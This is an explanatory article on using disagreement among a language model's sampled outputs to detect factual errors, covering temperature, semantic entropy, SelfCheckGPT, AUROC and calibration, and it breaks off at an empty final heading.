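# How reliably disagreement between sampled outputs reveals factual errors in language models

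## Factual errors, repeated sampling and how a detector is scored

Large language models sometimes make false statements. A common way to look for them is to give the model the same input several times and compare the outputs. Disagreement is a sign that a statement may be false, while agreement is some evidence that it is true. The method is appealing mainly because it needs no encyclopedia, search engine or human expert. It fails predictably in two cases, when the model repeats a falsehood and when its outputs differ but are all true.

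### Why one prompt yields many outputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of picking a token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so in principle it returns the same output every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and an output produced this way is called a *sample*. An early draw can change everything after it. For example, a biography whose second sentence opens with "Her father" will go on to family, while one whose second sentence opens with "After university"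 will go on to career.

*Temperature* is a number that sets how strongly the draw favours the probable tokens. In the formula that *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) gives, every score is first divided by the temperature T:

P(token) = exp(score / T) / Σ exp(score′ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. The ranking never changes, and no knowledge enters or leaves the model; only the frequency with which the weaker candidate surfaces is different. Two further settings, top-k and top-p, cut off the improbable tail before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen level.

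Experiments on disagreement often sample answers at two temperatures. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) graded one answer drawn at temperature 0.1 and measured disagreement among ten others drawn at temperature 1. The graded answer therefore need not be among the samples used to measure disagreement.

Users of the strongest current models have less control over sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic likewise tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2. Users can still send the same prompt repeatedly, but they have to accept whatever spread of answers the company's settings produce, and a result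 obtained at temperature 1 on an open model may not carry over.

### False of the world, or absent from the source

*Hallucination*, the usual word for what these detectors look for, covers two faults. A *factual error* is a false statement about the world. An *unfaithful statement* is a statement in a summary that the source text does not support, whether or not it is true.

A news article used as an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows how faithfulness to a source differs from factual accuracy. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it never gives the year of the election. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is true but unfaithful. The same summary named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is unfaithful and false. If the article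 had misprinted the year Goldsmith entered Parliament as 2001 instead of 2010, a summary sentence that copied "2001" would be faithful but false.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" from machine translation and summarization, where output was judged against the source text, to its present broad use, where output is often judged against facts about the world. In their example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count that reply as a hallucination, but a researcher who works on general question answering might not. A claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% therefore means little without specifying which kind. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty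 Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, keep the word and split it into "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination.

For the summarizers of 2020, "unsupported" was a fair stand-in for "false". Maynez and colleagues had human annotators check summaries of 500 articles, and over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the source was wrong. "Unsupported" is probably a worse stand-in now, because the models with the most general pretraining in that study had the highest share of true additions, and today's models have had far more such pretraining.

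### Errors that change and errors that repeat

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They attribute such guesses partly to how developers test models. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help the score.

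Farquhar and colleagues call an output a *confabulation* if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

A model can also give the same false answer every time if it has learned a common misconception from its training data or reasons wrongly in a systematic way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a *self-consistent error*. They count an error as self-consistent only if the greedy answer is wrong and all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 mean the same as that answer. Used more loosely, the term also covers errors repeated in nearly all samples. Comparing samples cannot expose such errors, and Tan and colleagues found that a leading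 method of this type did about as well as chance on them.

Whether an error counts as a confabulation or a self-consistent error depends on the sampling as well as on the model. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each one token long, and at temperature 1 it gives the wrong one with probability 0.9. Fifteen samples will then all be wrong in about one trial in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). At temperature 0.5 the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all fifteen samples will be wrong in about five trials in six. The same error would usually count as a confabulation at temperature 1 and as a self-consistent error at temperature 0.5. Figures for how common each kind is are therefore hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of samples.

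### Misses and false alarms

Detecting errors by repeated sampling relies on the idea that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which presents an early detector of this type, compares two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of Messi may put a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread almost evenly over many continuations, because the name fits thousands of people. *Sampling-based uncertainty* is any score computed from how much several samples for one input differ. To turn the score into a detector, the user sets a threshold and flags every output that scores above it.

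Both halves of the reasoning have exceptions. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in all ten samples. The samples agree perfectly, so the disagreement score is as low as it can be, and the result is a *miss*, a wrong output that the detector does not flag.

Farquhar and colleagues observed the opposite failure when they asked a model for the date the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave just 1998. Both are right, but the method treated them as different answers and flagged the output. This is a *false alarm*, a correct output or a correct part of one that the detector flags.

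### What can differ between two samples

Samples can differ in wording, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" do when they give the same answer to the same question. They can also differ in which facts they select. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate a sentence of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next the person's profession, without the two conflicting. Finally, samples can differ in what they assert, as in the two answers about sotorasib's target, at most one of which is right.

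Only a difference in what the samples assert is direct evidence of a guess. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML, the same researchers contrast a model with many ways to say one thing and a model with many things to say. This contrast separates out variation in wording but groups the other two kinds of variation together, since a model with many true things to say also fits the second description. The BSkyB answers fit it too, because one sample adds a day and a month that another leaves out.

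Some questions, such as "Name a river in France", have many right answers, so a model can give a different one each time without making a mistake. Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the question or the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature and epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which a small OpenAI model got wrong. An error detector is meant to find epistemic uncertainty, but raw disagreement mixes the two, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not try to tell them apart.

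### Entropy, entailment and AUROC

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. If the different answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten samples give the same answer, H is 0. If eight give one answer and two give another, H is 0.50. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Computing H requires first deciding which samples count as the same answer. If only identically worded samples count as the same, three ways of saying "Paris" raise the entropy even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues propose, avoids this by grouping samples by meaning before counting them.

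Grouping by meaning usually relies on *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. "BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "BSkyB's digital service launched in 1998", but the second does not entail the first, because the service could have launched in May. Two sentences that entail each other, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France", mean the same thing. Entailment can also depend on the question being answered. "Paris" entails very little on its own, but it entails the full sentence when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

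A trained model usually makes these judgments, labeling each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that neither of the other two holds. In principle, these labels can separate the kinds of variation. Entailment in both directions suggests that the texts differ only in wording, and entailment in one direction suggests that one text adds a detail. A neutral pair may report different facts, while a contradiction means that the samples assert incompatible things. A score that checks only for entailment in both directions treats all the other cases alike, which is why the BSkyB answers looked like a disagreement.

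*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a detector works. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

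The AUROC of 0.83 describes the detector's ranking and does not depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example misses one of the two errors and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both errors but keeps the false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but still misses one error.

### Working without a reference

Checking a statement against a database works only for facts that the database contains, as Manakul and colleagues point out, and methods that use token probabilities need access that a company may not give. Comparing samples requires only the text of the outputs. Farquhar and colleagues stress that it can also be used on questions whose answers the people overseeing the model do not know. However, it takes more computation, and OATML estimates that semantic entropy requires roughly ten times as much as a plain answer.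 The score is also based only on comparing a model's outputs with one another, not with the source text or the world, so a high score on a sentence in a summary does not show whether the sentence is false, is unfaithful to the source or has neither fault.

Anyone who builds such a detector has to decide how many samples to draw and how to turn them into a number. They must also judge whether agreement between samples is good evidence of accuracy for the model and questions at hand, and decide how to treat true but optional detail that appears in only some samples. For long texts, they need to choose whether to score the whole passage, each sentence or each *claim*, meaning one checkable statement. For summaries, they must decide whether the target is factual errors or unfaithful statements, and whether to use disagreement alone or combine it with other features to estimate risk. Finally,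 they have to pick the test data and a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

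## How to turn a set of samples into an uncertainty score

A score can describe one output or a whole question. SelfCheckGPT takes the output that the user will read and measures how inconsistent it is with the other samples. Semantic entropy measures how widely all the samples spread. The two scores can differ for the same set of samples. If nine of ten samples give answer A and one gives answer B, semantic entropy is low. But if the user reads B, checking it against the other nine will produce a high uncertainty score.

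### Checking one output against the others

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for passages of several sentences. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people, then drew 20 more passages per person at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of the original passage, giving higher scores to sentences that fit the 20 samples less well. They tried five ways of measuring fit.

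| Variant | How it compares a sentence with the samples | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample and subtracts the average similarity from 1 | 82.0 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers as the passage | 84.3 |
| N-gram | Fits a simple word-frequency model to the passages and looks for the least probable word in the sentence | 85.6 |
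| Entailment | Uses a trained model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 |

The last column shows how well each variant ranks inaccurate sentences above accurate ones. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so a random ranking would score about 73. The best score using GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5.

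The entailment and prompt variants did best, but both handle silence oddly. Often a sample neither supports nor contradicts a sentence, because it simply covers other ground. An entailment model has a label for this case, neutral, but the entailment variant leaves that label out. It takes the model's raw scores for entailment (zₑ) and contradiction (z_c) and computes

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

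and then averages over the samples. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and 0 for entailment. With all three labels in the formula, the probability of contradiction would be 0.02. Without neutral it is 0.73, and if the two small scores change places it is 0.27. A silent sample can therefore push the score either way, depending on a small difference between two labels that both had almost no probability.

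In the prompt variant, a language model answers Yes or No to whether each sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, No as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. These other replies made up about 2% of the total in an early trial. If a sample does not mention what the sentence says, the correct reply is No, so the sample counts as 1, just as it would if it contradicted the sentence. A true sentence that 4 of the 20 samples support and 16 leave out would therefore score 0.8.

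The prompt variant also requires a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, and checking each sentence against 20 samples takes 160 calls to a language model. Manakul and colleagues regard the entailment variant as the practical compromise. Every variant improved with more samples, with diminishing returns, and the n-gram variant needed the most samples before it levelled off.

### Grouping answers by meaning

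Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version in 2024. They sample ten answers per question, with top-p set to 0.9 and top-k to 50, and ask the model to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

The next step sorts the answers into groups by meaning. The first answer starts a group. A judge model then compares each later answer with one member of every existing group. Given the question and both answers, it checks separately whether each answer entails the other. If both do, the new answer joins the group. If it fits no group, it starts its own. One member per group is enough in principle, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

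The last step computes the entropy over the groups. The simpler version, *discrete semantic entropy*, uses each group's share of the answers. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

where a *nat* is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.

The original version weights each answer by its likelihood. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so Farquhar and colleagues average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. They concede that this length normalization has little theoretical justification. The procedure then adds up the weights in each group and divides by the total. Suppose each of the six answers in the largest group has a weight of 0.5, each of the three in the second group has 0.4,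 and the lone answer has 0.2. The groups add up to 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2, and their shares become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.76 because the model gave the lone answer little probability.

In practice, the choice of weighting seems to matter little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detected errors about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two sets of shares were nearly identical on average. Likelihoods helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample. A detector that uses only the text therefore loses little accuracy by going without them.

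Grouping samples by meaning helps most when they say the same thing in different words. When asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, Llama 2 70B gave differently worded sentences that all named the industrial sector. Entropy over exact wordings flagged the answer, but semantic entropy did not. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the same model linked it to cell movement in one sample, meiosis in another and fat metabolism in a third, and both scores flagged the answer.

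### Scores without hard groups

Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a model's judgments of it may not be, so the entropy can depend on the order in which answers are grouped. Suppose a model judges A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins A, C starts its own group and the entropy is 0.64. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) drops hard groups because of noise in the judgments and this sensitivity to order.

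The alternative is to measure the degree of similarity between every pair of answers. The simplest such score, lexical similarity, averages the word overlap over all pairs, with low overlap meaning high uncertainty. Graph scores treat each answer as a point and the similarity between two answers as the weight of the line joining them. One of these scores, U_EigV, sets each weight to the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. It then computes the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the points are, and sums 1 − λ over the eigenvalues below 1. If the answers fall into completely separate groups of equivalent answers, the result is the number of groups. If the groups are partly connected, the result is not a whole number.

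With two answers, and assuming each entails itself with certainty, the sum simplifies to 2 / (1 + w), where w is the weight between them. Equivalent answers give 1 and unrelated answers give 2. If one answer entails the other but not the reverse, as with "1 October 1998" and "1998", w is 0.5 and the score is 1.33. A method that requires two-way entailment would count these answers as two meanings, which is how correct detail causes false alarms.

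*Kernel language entropy* (KLE) also starts from a graph of entailment labels, and it gives a neutral pair half the weight of an entailing one. It then smooths the graph and computes an entropy from the resulting matrix. *Semantic nearest neighbour entropy* (SNNE) uses no graph and gives a low score when most answers have close neighbours. Both methods have settings that the user must choose, such as the amount of smoothing, and McCabe and colleagues object that their scores are harder to interpret than a count of meanings.

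Another approach measures the distance between answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scales the arrows to length 1 and computes the volume of the box they span. For two answers, the squared volume is 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity, so it rises from 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 to 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5. The score is the logarithm of the squared volume, computed after reducing the number of dimensions. In tests on answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with 20 samples per question, the score reached an AUROC of 0.797 on trivia questions, against 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. On questions from the SQuAD dataset, the figures were 0.688, 0.649 and 0.624.

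Li and Du point out that embeddings can place two statements close together because they share a topic, even when the statements conflict. For example, an embedding may barely separate "KRAS G12C" from "KRAS G12D", which differ by one letter. Li and Du therefore multiply embedding similarity by a score for entailment in both directions, so that a pair counts as similar only if both scores are high. Each answer can then belong partly to several groups. They summarize the result with Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with an adjustable parameter that sets how much rare meanings count.

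### The 2024 results and what came after

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral 7B. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. Some datasets supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld it because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passage. GPT-4 marked each low-temperature answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

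Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790. The results were stable, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The baselines did clearly worse:

- Naive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the token sequences without grouping them, reached 0.691.
- P(True) reached 0.698. It shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main one is true and reads off the probability of "True". The prompt also contained up to 20 solved examples.
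- Embedding regression, a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer is correct, reached 0.687. It did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues interpret the 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the answers counted as wrong included self-consistent errors, which the method cannot detect.

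These models date from 2023, and later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) found that semantic entropy had a large lead on Llama 2 7B, where P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.47, worse than chance. On the newer and stronger Mistral Small 24B, P(True) reached 0.73 on Google queries and 0.84 on arithmetic, only slightly below the 0.76 and 0.87 of discrete semantic entropy from five samples. Today's best models are stronger still, so the gap reported in 2024 may not hold for them.

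McCabe and colleagues found a different order. They ranked eleven scores by how often each beat the others across five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. KLE and U_EigV shared the top places. Predictive entropy, which treats every distinct wording as a different answer, came third or fourth. Semantic entropy, in both its likelihood and discrete versions, ranked between seventh and eleventh. This contradicts the 2024 finding that grouping answers by meaning works better than not grouping them. The studies used different models, sampling settings and judges, and neither isolates the cause of the contradiction. A builder choosing between these scores should test them on the actual model and questions, which takes little extra computation once the samples exist because every score can use the same ones.

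### Temperature and the judge of equivalence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from samples drawn at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, while Ciosek and colleagues kept the same temperatures because generating more answers to tune them was too expensive. Changing the temperature changes the size of the scores, even if the ranking of questions stays the same. If a model gives one short answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0.22 at temperature 0.5 and 0.64 at temperature 2. A threshold of 0.4 would flag this question at temperatures 1 and 2 but not at 0.5. Anyone who changes the temperature, or whose provider does, has to set the threshold again.

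The choice of judge matters because every wrong verdict adds or removes a group. Farquhar and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, a general chatbot, with DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained only to label entailment. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. McCabe and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeBERTa. A person had sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions into groups, and McCabe and colleagues measured how often each judge's grouping matched the person's on whether two answers belonged together. On questions whose answers had several meanings, GPT-4o-mini matched the person on 84% of pairs and DeBERTa on 85%. On questions whose answers all meant the same thing, GPT-4o-mini matched on 80% and DeBERTa on 89%.

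The figures for questions with a single meaning are more worrying. If all the answers mean the same, a judge can only go wrong by splitting them, and every split adds entropy that the model's answers did not have. Even a figure of 89% corresponds to roughly 6 of 100 equivalent answers being put in a second group, which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.23. The small model was at least as good as the chatbot here and much cheaper to run, so McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

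### What a small sample misses

An answer that the model gives with probability 0.1 is absent from five samples 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and from ten samples 35% of the time. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An answer that never appears adds nothing to the entropy, so entropy scores from few samples are too low on average.

Small samples underestimate entropy on average. If a model gives three different answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69, and it averages 0.37. The average rises to 0.67 with five samples and 0.78 with ten. McCabe and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models when they compared small samples with semantic entropy computed from 100 answers. Weighting by likelihood did not help, because answers missing from the sample are still left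 out of the calculation.

Small samples harm detection more by making scores noisy and tied than by making them too low on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking every score by the same factor would leave it unchanged. With two samples, every question gets one of two scores, and the example above would get a score of 0 in 46% of trials, the same as a question to which the model always gives the same answer.

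Drawing more samples would help, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of samples. Ten answers that all differ need 45 comparisons, each in two directions, for a total of 90 verdicts. Five answers need at most 20. Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify call ten answers per prompt prohibitively expensive for many practical uses. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have therefore tried to get more information from fewer samples.

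### Correcting the underestimate

McCabe and colleagues borrow from ecology, where a biologist who has caught ten animals wants to know how many species remain unseen. The clue is the number of species caught exactly once. If many meanings appear only once in the sample, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. With n samples, k observed meanings and f₁ meanings seen once, the estimated total is

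kn / (n − f₁)

For the 6, 3 and 1 split this gives 3 × 10 / 9 ≈ 3.3 meanings instead of 3. The formula fails when every answer is different, so their "hybrid" estimate uses U_EigV in that case and otherwise uses the larger of U_EigV and the formula's result. The corrected entropy then reduces the share of each observed meaning to leave room for unseen ones, and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed. If U_EigV is no larger than 3.3, the example's entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

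With ten samples, entropy with this correction was closer to the 100-answer value than plain discrete entropy for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. Detection improved less. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth of the eleven scores, still behind U_EigV, and the estimated number of meanings alone did at least as well. The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, Gemma 3 12B gave a very rare answer early on, and the corrected score was more than ten times too high.

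Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian method to estimate the entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. They start with beliefs about how many meanings the answers to a question can have, which they learn from 200 other prompts, and beliefs about how probable each meaning is. They update these beliefs with every new answer. They also use the answer's probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the model gave one particular sentence with probability 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, and with only one alternative meaning the entropy cannot exceed 0.20. Even a single sample can therefore be informative. The method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it uses fewer samples on easy questions than on hard ones.

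The Bayesian score needed 41% fewer answers than the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC. The gain was largest with few samples. On trivia questions with Llama 2 7B, the Bayesian score reached 0.737 from two samples, against 0.670 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. For Mistral Small on the same dataset, the two methods were effectively equal at five samples, with 0.691 and 0.688.

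*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a deliberate search for meanings missing from the samples. The method finds the words that carry most of an answer's meaning, replaces one with another word that was probable under the model at that point, and lets the model continue from there. This makes rare answers appear too often, so the method gives each of them a lower weight, proportional to the probability of the forced word. It also estimates the number of meanings from the model's uncertainty about its first answer, so it needs no training prompts.

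With an average of two samples per question, the method had a mean AUROC of 0.80 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.71 for the strongest earlier method. With five samples, the scores were 0.86 and 0.81. On trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive stopping contributed more than the deliberate search. Replacing adaptive stopping with a fixed number of samples lowered the two-sample AUROC from 0.855 to 0.798, while removing the search lowered it to 0.823.

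Sun and colleagues count a question as hallucinated if any of three sampled answers is wrong. Varied answers are more likely to include a wrong one, even if the answer the user would normally see is right, so this rule probably favours every score based on disagreement. The absolute numbers therefore need care and are hard to compare with the 0.790 from 2024.

Both Bayesian methods need token probabilities, and the search also needs control over individual tokens. Users of GPT-6 Astra have neither, so only the ecological correction works for such models, because it uses text alone.

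Even a perfect entropy estimate misses the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the true entropy is zero. A better estimate can also make a false alarm worse. When a question has many right answers, the true entropy can be high, and correcting for unseen answers raises the score towards that value. McCabe and colleagues describe all these scores as indicators of semantic diversity, not direct measures of factual inaccuracy. Their correction also does not fix mistakes in how the judge groups answers. A judge that splits equivalent answers inflates the entropy, while a small sample deflates it, so correcting only for the small sample can leave the score further from the true entropy.

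## When agreement between samples is evidence of accuracy

When a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, the agreement is reassuring only if such answers are usually right. If they are right about nine times in ten, a user can treat the agreement rate as the probability that the answer is correct. Agreement matches accuracy in this way for some models on some kinds of question, and there is a plausible theory of why.

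### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a property they call *semantic calibration*. They draw 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The largest group's answer is the model's prediction, and that group's share of the samples is the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if its predictions are right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Because calibration is defined for a particular set of questions, a model can be calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on other subjects.

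In its initial training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Training reduces the model's *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges even though pretraining doesn't directly target it, because a miscalibrated model could still easily reduce its loss.

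Suppose a model answers a group of questions with two possible answers each. It gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. The average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.70. The model could reduce this to 0.67 without learning any new facts, by lowering the probability to 0.6 whenever it is 70% sure.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its loss cannot be reduced by shifting the probability of its favourite answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

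How easily a model can adjust the overall probability of an answer depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any of the answer. It can do that only if its internal state already indicates how likely it is to end up at Paris. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" and much less so for a problem that takes twenty lines of algebra. Nakkiran and colleagues support this part of the argument with experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

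### What the theory predicts and what the experiments found

The theory predicts that *base models*, which have had only pretraining, are calibrated when they answer immediately. This prediction doesn't apply to models trained with reinforcement learning, because that training rewards good answers instead of reducing cross-entropy loss. It also doesn't apply to *chain-of-thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the model usually can't predict its answer at the first token.

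Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using grade-school and competition mathematics, trivia and deliberately hard factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Model size made no visible difference to calibration. Small models are wrong far more often, but their samples disagree correspondingly more.

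Many of the models with further training were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example instructions and responses, still with cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further with *direct preference optimization*, which pushes a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated.

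Base models that used chain-of-thought reasoning were underconfident on grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately. Models with further training that reasoned first were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems.

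Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions the add-on could predict well also tended to be well calibrated.

All this is good evidence for the theory, but it is of limited help in building a detector. Almost every model in use has been trained further after pretraining, and the strongest ones reason before they answer, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to be calibrated.

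### Calibration is not detection

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, agreement may not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% agreement and gets 45 right, then answers another 50 with 50% agreement and gets 25 right. Pairing each of the 30 wrong answers with each of the 70 right ones gives 2,100 pairs. The wrong answer has less agreement in 25 × 45 = 1,125 pairs and more in 5 × 25 = 125. The other 850 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 ≈ 0.74.

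The model is perfectly calibrated here, but the detector falls short because half of the questions have 50% agreement, which does not show which of them the model got wrong. If all 100 questions had 70% agreement, calibration could still be perfect, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Conversely, if every right answer had 99% agreement and every wrong one 95%, the model would be badly overconfident, but the AUROC would be 1. Training that worsens calibration therefore does not necessarily worsen detection, although users can no longer read agreement as the probability that an answer is correct.

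An imperfect ranking can still be useful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has roughly three billion parameters and is available to app developers. When asked how sure it was, the model nearly always gave a figure around 99%, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on arithmetic word problems). Comparing five samples, as SelfCheckGPT does, separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic.

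Pandey and colleagues then withheld the answer whenever the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%, but only 28% of the questions still got an answer. They withheld about 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also about 20 of the 44 right ones.

Results can also differ a lot between similar models. On a trivia benchmark, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.69 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.89 with Qwen2.5 3B. The confidence intervals are wide, 0.50 to 0.86 and 0.80 to 0.96, so the true gap may be smaller. With Llama, a simple baseline based only on shared wording scored 0.84, higher than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, but the differences were within the margin of error.

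### Errors that survive resampling

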